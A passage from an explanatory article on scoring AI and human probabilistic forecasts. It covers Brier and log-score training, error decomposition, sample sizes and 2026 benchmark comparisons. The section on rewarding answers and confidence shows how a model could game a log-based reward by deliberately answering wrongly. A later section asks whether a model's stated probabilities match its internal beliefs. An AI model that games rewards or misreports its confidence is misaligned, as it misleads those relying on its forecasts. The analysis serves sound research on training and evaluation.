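Proper scores share the same best report, but they can still produce different results in training. Training stops long before the model reaches the maximum score on every question, and each score penalizes some mistakes more heavily than others. The amount of computation also differed. On average, the Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the spherical one. Turtel and colleagues used the same settings for every reward, so a score that did badly might do better with settings chosen to suit it.

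Brier and log training did differ consistently across the three seeds in the type of error they produced. Satopää and colleagues had earlier developed a statistical model that divides forecasting errors into bias, lack of information, and noise (random variation unrelated to the outcome). By its estimates, Brier training made forecasts more informative about the outcome, while log training led to less noise and less bias. Averaging several forecasts from one model can remove some of the noise, so Brier training is slightly better for an organisation that can do this. Log training is better for one that will act on a single forecast. But this evidence comes from one model and one set of news questions.

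### Several forecasts of one event

Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet on only 1,028 events, but had it forecast each one on three to ten dates, which produced 3,965 forecasting tasks. Each forecast gets its own score against the event's final outcome, so the best report on each date is the probability that the evidence supports at that time, just as it is when a human forecaster revises a forecast.

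To measure the benefit, Ye and colleagues trained a second version on the same events with only one date for each, using the same number and size of training updates. On the test events, using several dates improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 47.2% to 50.5%. The Brier score improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The main AlphaBet models trained on the Brier score, so these results support scoring forecasts from several dates but provide little evidence about the log score in particular.

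Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not help, and gave a Brier score of 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because training rewarded each date separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

A model that does its own research can miss evidence or state the wrong probability given the evidence it has. Ye and colleagues prove that, if there is no leakage, the expected loss is the sum of the losses from these two errors. In the earlier example, a forecaster who doesn't read the project accounts loses 0.182 nats under the log score. If the remaining evidence supports 0.7 and the forecaster reports 0.9, they lose another 0.154 nats, for a total of 0.336.

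To measure the two gaps separately, the researchers saved the articles each model had found and swapped them between the models. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original's. When a given model read the trained model's articles instead of the original's, its score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the measured gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, not from finding better evidence.

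Rewarding only the forecast can make a model's research worse. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster, an earlier method that supplies fixed articles during training. When that model later had to search for itself, it used its research tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and its Brier score got worse.

After training, AlphaBet's log score was still on average 0.399 nats below that of the human crowd forecast for the same event and date. Before training, the gap was 0.726 nats.

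### Rewarding the answer as well as the confidence

Some training programs ask a model to answer a question and state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reward both by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence. They show that using the log score instead is unsafe because it has no lower limit.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and honestly reports a confidence of 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 for correctness minus an expected log-score penalty of 0.673, or −0.073. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0, its reward is 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

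With the Brier score, an honest model's expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the most likely answer always has the highest expected reward. The log score can also ensure this if the program limits the stated confidence and rewards correct answers enough. If confidence must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, a correct answer has to be worth at least 6.91 points.

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with one based only on correctness, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error was 0.03 with their reward and 0.37 with the other, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

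### Honest reports and internal beliefs

The log score gives a person who wants a high score a reason to report their belief. Training a language model on the log score makes high-scoring reports more likely without needing the model to want anything. This doesn't guarantee that the reports match the probability the model represents internally.

The table of numbers in Bereket and Leskovec's first test achieved almost perfect calibration without having any beliefs to report honestly or hide. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their language model's well-calibrated predictions needn't reflect careful reasoning about uncertainty. Lee and colleagues explain that it is easier in forecasting than in other reinforcement learning tasks for a model to earn rewards without learning to reason properly. On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning will often still produce a probability on the right side of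 one half.

AlphaBet's results are consistent with a partly superficial improvement. When the researchers gave the models only the question, without any articles, the trained model's Brier score was still 0.035 better than the original's. More than half of its advantage in stating probabilities therefore didn't depend on reading the articles, perhaps because it had learned which numbers usually score well. In the experiments with standard GRPO, training worsened the stated probabilities by making them far more extreme, but it barely changed which outcome the model rated most likely.

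There is still some reason to expect honesty. Suppose a model can tell projects with a 0.6 chance of finishing on time from equally common projects with a 0.8 chance, but reports 0.7 for both. It is perfectly calibrated, yet it loses about 0.024 nats per forecast on average by hiding the difference. The log score therefore rewards a model for using everything it knows that bears on the outcome. This incentive is weak, because the score for a report of 0.7 varies by 0.847 nats depending on whether the project finishes on time, so training needs many questions to detect a gain of 0.024. The incentive also applies only to the kinds of question that appear in training. A model that learned to report honestly on news events might not do so when a project manager is hoping for good news.

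Xu and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may be coherent and still not be the reasoning that led to its forecast, and that this is hard to detect while the outcome is unknown.

A more direct approach is to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the model's internal activity. Damani and colleagues used one on the model that they had rewarded only for correct answers. The model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with a ranking score of 0.50. The probe scored 0.55, which is barely better. This hints that the model's internal activity contained slightly more information about its reliability than its stated confidence did. But the model rewarded for calibration was a different one, so the experiment doesn't show whether calibration training closes such a gap. Even a successful probe would show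 only that the information is present, not that the model uses it as a belief.

Consistency is easier to check than honesty. Lee and colleagues note that language models often give probabilities for an event and its opposite that don't add up to 100%. Such a model has no single belief for its report to match. Damani and colleagues found that training with the Brier score made their model less likely to express high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question, which reduces one obstacle to honesty.

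An organisation could also check the model's forecasts using the definition of belief based on choices between bets. It could ask the model for the chance that the warehouse will finish on time and then, in a separate conversation, ask whether it would buy insurance against a delay at various prices. If the model reports 0.7 but consistently chooses as if the chance were 0.9, its report doesn't match the probability that guides its decisions, even if it has scored well on past questions.

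## Judging a forecaster's record

A forecaster's average log score depends on skill, luck and how hard the questions were. Difficulty often has the largest effect, and its effect is the easiest to remove.

### The same questions on the same dates

Suppose one forecaster answers questions whose true probabilities are all 0.5, and reports 0.5 every time. The average log score is −0.693. Another answers questions whose true probabilities are all 0.95, but reports 0.8 every time, and averages −0.292. The second forecaster looks far better, although only the first reported the true probabilities.

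Question difficulty can even change the score of forecasts that stay the same. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on a scale based on the Brier score. The superforecasters made their only forecasts in July 2024. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that their published score still fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and the pool had become harder.

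A forecaster's record can be judged by comparing it with baseline forecasts for the same questions on the same dates and averaging the differences in score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this as the standard way to compare two forecasters. The baseline might be a colleague's forecasts, a market price or the usual rate of on-time finishes. Metaculus's Peer score uses the other entrants' forecasts as the baseline.

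The date of a forecast matters because later forecasts can use more news. For 3,175 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Dominus compared the market price on the day forecasts were due with the price ten days earlier. The later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084 (lower is better).

Most ForecastBench entrants see the earlier market price, so copying it is a natural baseline. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better on market questions than copying the price would have. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so a respectable score may come entirely from the price.

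### Splitting the average loss

A comparison with a baseline shows who did better, but not why. To find out, group the forecasts by the probability stated. For group k, write wₖ for its share of the questions, qₖ for the report and oₖ for the frequency with which the events happened. Write ō for the frequency over all the questions. The average log loss in group k is

−oₖ ln qₖ − (1 − oₖ) ln(1 − qₖ) = H(oₖ) + D(oₖ‖qₖ),

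where H is entropy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average of H(oₖ) over the groups equals H(ō) minus the average divergence of the group frequencies from ō. The average log loss is therefore

H(ō) − Σ wₖ D(oₖ‖ō) + Σ wₖ D(oₖ‖qₖ).

A forecaster's average log loss equals the uncertainty of the questions, minus the information in the forecasts, plus the calibration error. Uncertainty is the loss from reporting the overall frequency every time. Information is how much the forecaster can reduce that loss by sorting events into more and less likely groups. Calibration error, measured here in nats, is the loss added by assigning the wrong probabilities to those groups.

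Suppose three forecasters assess the same 100 projects. Of the 50 simple projects, 45 finish on time, and of the 50 complicated ones, 25 do. Asha gives every project a 0.7 probability of finishing on time. Ravi gives simple projects 0.95 and complicated ones 0.4, and Carla gives them 0.99 and 0.2.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Information | Calibration error | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
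| Asha | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Ravi | 0.611 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 0.530 |
| Carla | 0.611 | 0.102 | 0.184 | 0.693 |

Carla sorted the projects as well as Ravi did, but exaggerated so much that she did no better than someone who always answers 0.5. If the pattern continues, the organisation can still use her forecasts by reading her 0.99 as 0.9 and her 0.2 as 0.5, which would lower her loss to 0.509. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that a similar correction, which fits a smooth curve to past forecasts and outcomes, improved the Brier score of Metaculus's AI entrants by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. This kind of correction can't improve Asha's forecasts, because they are already perfectly calibrated.

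Small groups make this split unreliable. Even a calibrated forecaster will show some calibration error, because observed frequencies vary by chance. With K groups and N questions, this error averages about K/(2N) nats, or 0.01 in this example. A calibrated forecaster giving Ravi's reports would show an error as large as his roughly one time in six, so his record is weak evidence of miscalibration. Carla's error is far too large for chance to explain. With 100 forecasts in ten groups, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.05. Chance also inflates the information term. If a group contains slightly different reports, as bins usually do, the three terms no longer add up exactly.

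### How many questions it takes

Suppose events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6. The first gains ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 nats on the second when the event happens and loses ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 when it doesn't. The average gain is

0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288 = 0.0216 nats.

The standard deviation of the gain on a single question is

(0.154 + 0.288) × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.202 nats,

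which is more than nine times the average. The standard error of an average over n independent questions is 0.202/√n. A common rule of thumb takes a difference seriously when it is at least two standard errors from zero. The expected lead reaches that size when

n = (2 × 0.202/0.0216)² ≈ 350.

After 100 independent questions, a forecaster who says 0.6 will still be ahead of one who correctly says 0.7 about 16% of the time. After about 350, the better forecaster's expected lead is two standard errors, but the measured lead will fall short of that in about half of such comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the organisation needs about 690 questions.

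For small errors, the number of questions needed to separate the two reports' scores by two standard errors is roughly 16p(1 − p) divided by the square of the gap between the reports. Halving the gap quadruples that number, so telling 0.7 from 0.65 takes about 1,400 questions.

Comparing the two forecasters takes far fewer questions when both answer the same ones, because their luck partly cancels. If they answered separate sets of equally difficult questions, each would need about 1,600 questions instead of 350.

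### Related questions and extreme misses

The calculation assumes independent questions. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and the differences between the two forecasters' scores have a correlation of r within each group. Then N questions provide about as much evidence as

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. If 350 projects come in groups of ten that share a supplier, and r is 0.3, they are worth about 95 independent projects. The organisation should add up the score differences within each group and calculate the standard error from the group totals.

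One extreme miss can outweigh hundreds of ordinary forecasts. If a forecaster gives an outcome a probability of 0.001, a rival gives it 0.3, and it occurs, the forecaster scores 5.7 nats less than the rival. At a gain of 0.0216 nats per question, the forecaster needs about 264 questions to make up the loss. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI entrant that lost 80 points on one Metaculus question because of a units error in its program. Recalculating the ranking with each question left out in turn shows whether one miss decides it.

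Misses that haven't happened yet are harder to allow for. Suppose events have a true probability of 0.99, and one forecaster says 0.99 while another says 0.999. The second has the worse expected score. But there is a 60% chance that all of the first 50 events happen, in which case the second forecaster leads by 0.009 nats on every question. Because the lead never varies, its estimated standard error is zero, and the usual test would wrongly rank the overconfident forecaster first with no uncertainty.

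### What the scores leave unexplained

Carla may have exaggerated to impress a manager, or she may have believed her forecasts. Ravi may have been unlucky. Asha may not have known which projects were simple, or she may have known and kept quiet to avoid upsetting the teams with complicated ones. Her scores would be the same either way. Only a comparison with someone like Ravi shows that useful information was available, and it still doesn't show that Asha had it.

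The best of many records tends to be a lucky one. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price on the due date. Before any correction for the number of tests, 437 were significantly worse. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would appear significantly better by chance. Two did, an AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster forecast. After the correction, none of the 527 significantly beat the market. Dominus still gives the two some credit because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

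A forecaster's record also covers only certain kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An organisation deciding whether to hire an extra crew needs conditional forecasts, so it should ask for the forecaster's record on conditional questions.

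### Checks before resolution

Some errors are visible before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives the warehouse a 0.7 chance of finishing on time and, separately, a 0.4 chance of not doing so, at least one number is wrong, because the two should sum to 1. Scored as two questions, these forecasts total −0.868 if the warehouse is on time and −2.120 if it is late. Reporting 0.652 and 0.348 instead would raise the total by about 0.011 nats in both cases. An inconsistent forecaster could therefore always have scored higher with a consistent pair of forecasts, whatever the true probability is.

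The organisation can check several other relationships:

- The probability of finishing by 31 July can't be lower than the probability of finishing by 30 June.
- The probability that both a permit and a delivery arrive can't exceed the probability of either one.
- If the delivery has a 0.8 chance of arriving on time, and the project has a 0.9 chance of finishing on time with it and 0.3 without it, the overall chance must be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

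A forecaster's revisions also help show whether they interpret evidence correctly. A forecaster who does can't predict the direction of their next revision, so the sum of their squared revisions should equal the fall in q(1 − q), on average over many questions, where q is the forecast probability. If a forecast moves from 0.7 to 0.9, then 0.6, then 0.8, the squared revisions add up to 0.17, but q(1 − q) falls by only 0.05. A gap like this on one question may be chance, but a similar average gap over many questions suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news.

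Language models fail some of these checks. For example, Lee and colleagues observe that models often give an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Xu and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in the input among the negative findings in their survey, so rewording a question is a useful check, as is repeating it. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which a supervising model had to settle large disagreements between forecasts in 21% of cases, but only 6% when the system searched for evidence in several rounds instead of one.

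However, these checks detect only contradictions. A forecaster who gives every project a 0.9 chance of finishing on time and a 0.1 chance of being late passes the first one, even if most of the projects will be late. Someone who wants to mislead the organisation can also give forecasts that don't contradict each other.

### People and AI systems in late 2026

Metaculus runs the most direct live comparison of AI and human forecasters that uses the log score. In its Spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Ten of the site's top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, and compared them with the Pros' combined forecasts. The head-to-head score works like a Peer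 score between two entrants, so 100 points equal one nat on a yes-or-no question. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.0 |

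The Summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the table. The gap was smaller than in Spring, but the estimate was less precise.

The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but neither 2026 season shows whether they have caught up with the Pros. The Spring interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true gap were 1.25 points, the expected gap would reach two standard errors only after about 840 questions. The Pros scored better on 64% of the Spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

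Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in Spring, and four did in Summer. Choosing which bots to combine also matters. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 Summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Luck can strongly affect placings near the top of a contest. In the Spring comparison between Pros and bots, the top Pro's average Peer score had a 95% interval of 6.4 points either side even after 99 questions, and the averages of the first- and twelfth-placed entrants were less than seven points apart.

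The forecasting company Preseen came third in the Spring Cup and missed the top five in the Summer Cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. Placings also depend on how many questions an entrant answers. One of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

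In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. With p-values this high, the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is common when data are noisy. The Institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

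Half of each round's 500 questions come from markets and forecasting sites, and the Institute generates the rest from public data series. The superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions, but it counts as much towards their overall score as their score on 521 data questions. On market questions, Dominus puts Cassi's Brier score 0.022 below the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters' 0.017 below it (0.002 to 0.035). The 0.005 difference between Cassi and the superforecasters is small compared with the width of either interval.

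The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions at different times. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compares improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting, but the Institute itself acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

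Forecasters with equal Brier scores may still have different log scores. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and at such extremes the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%.
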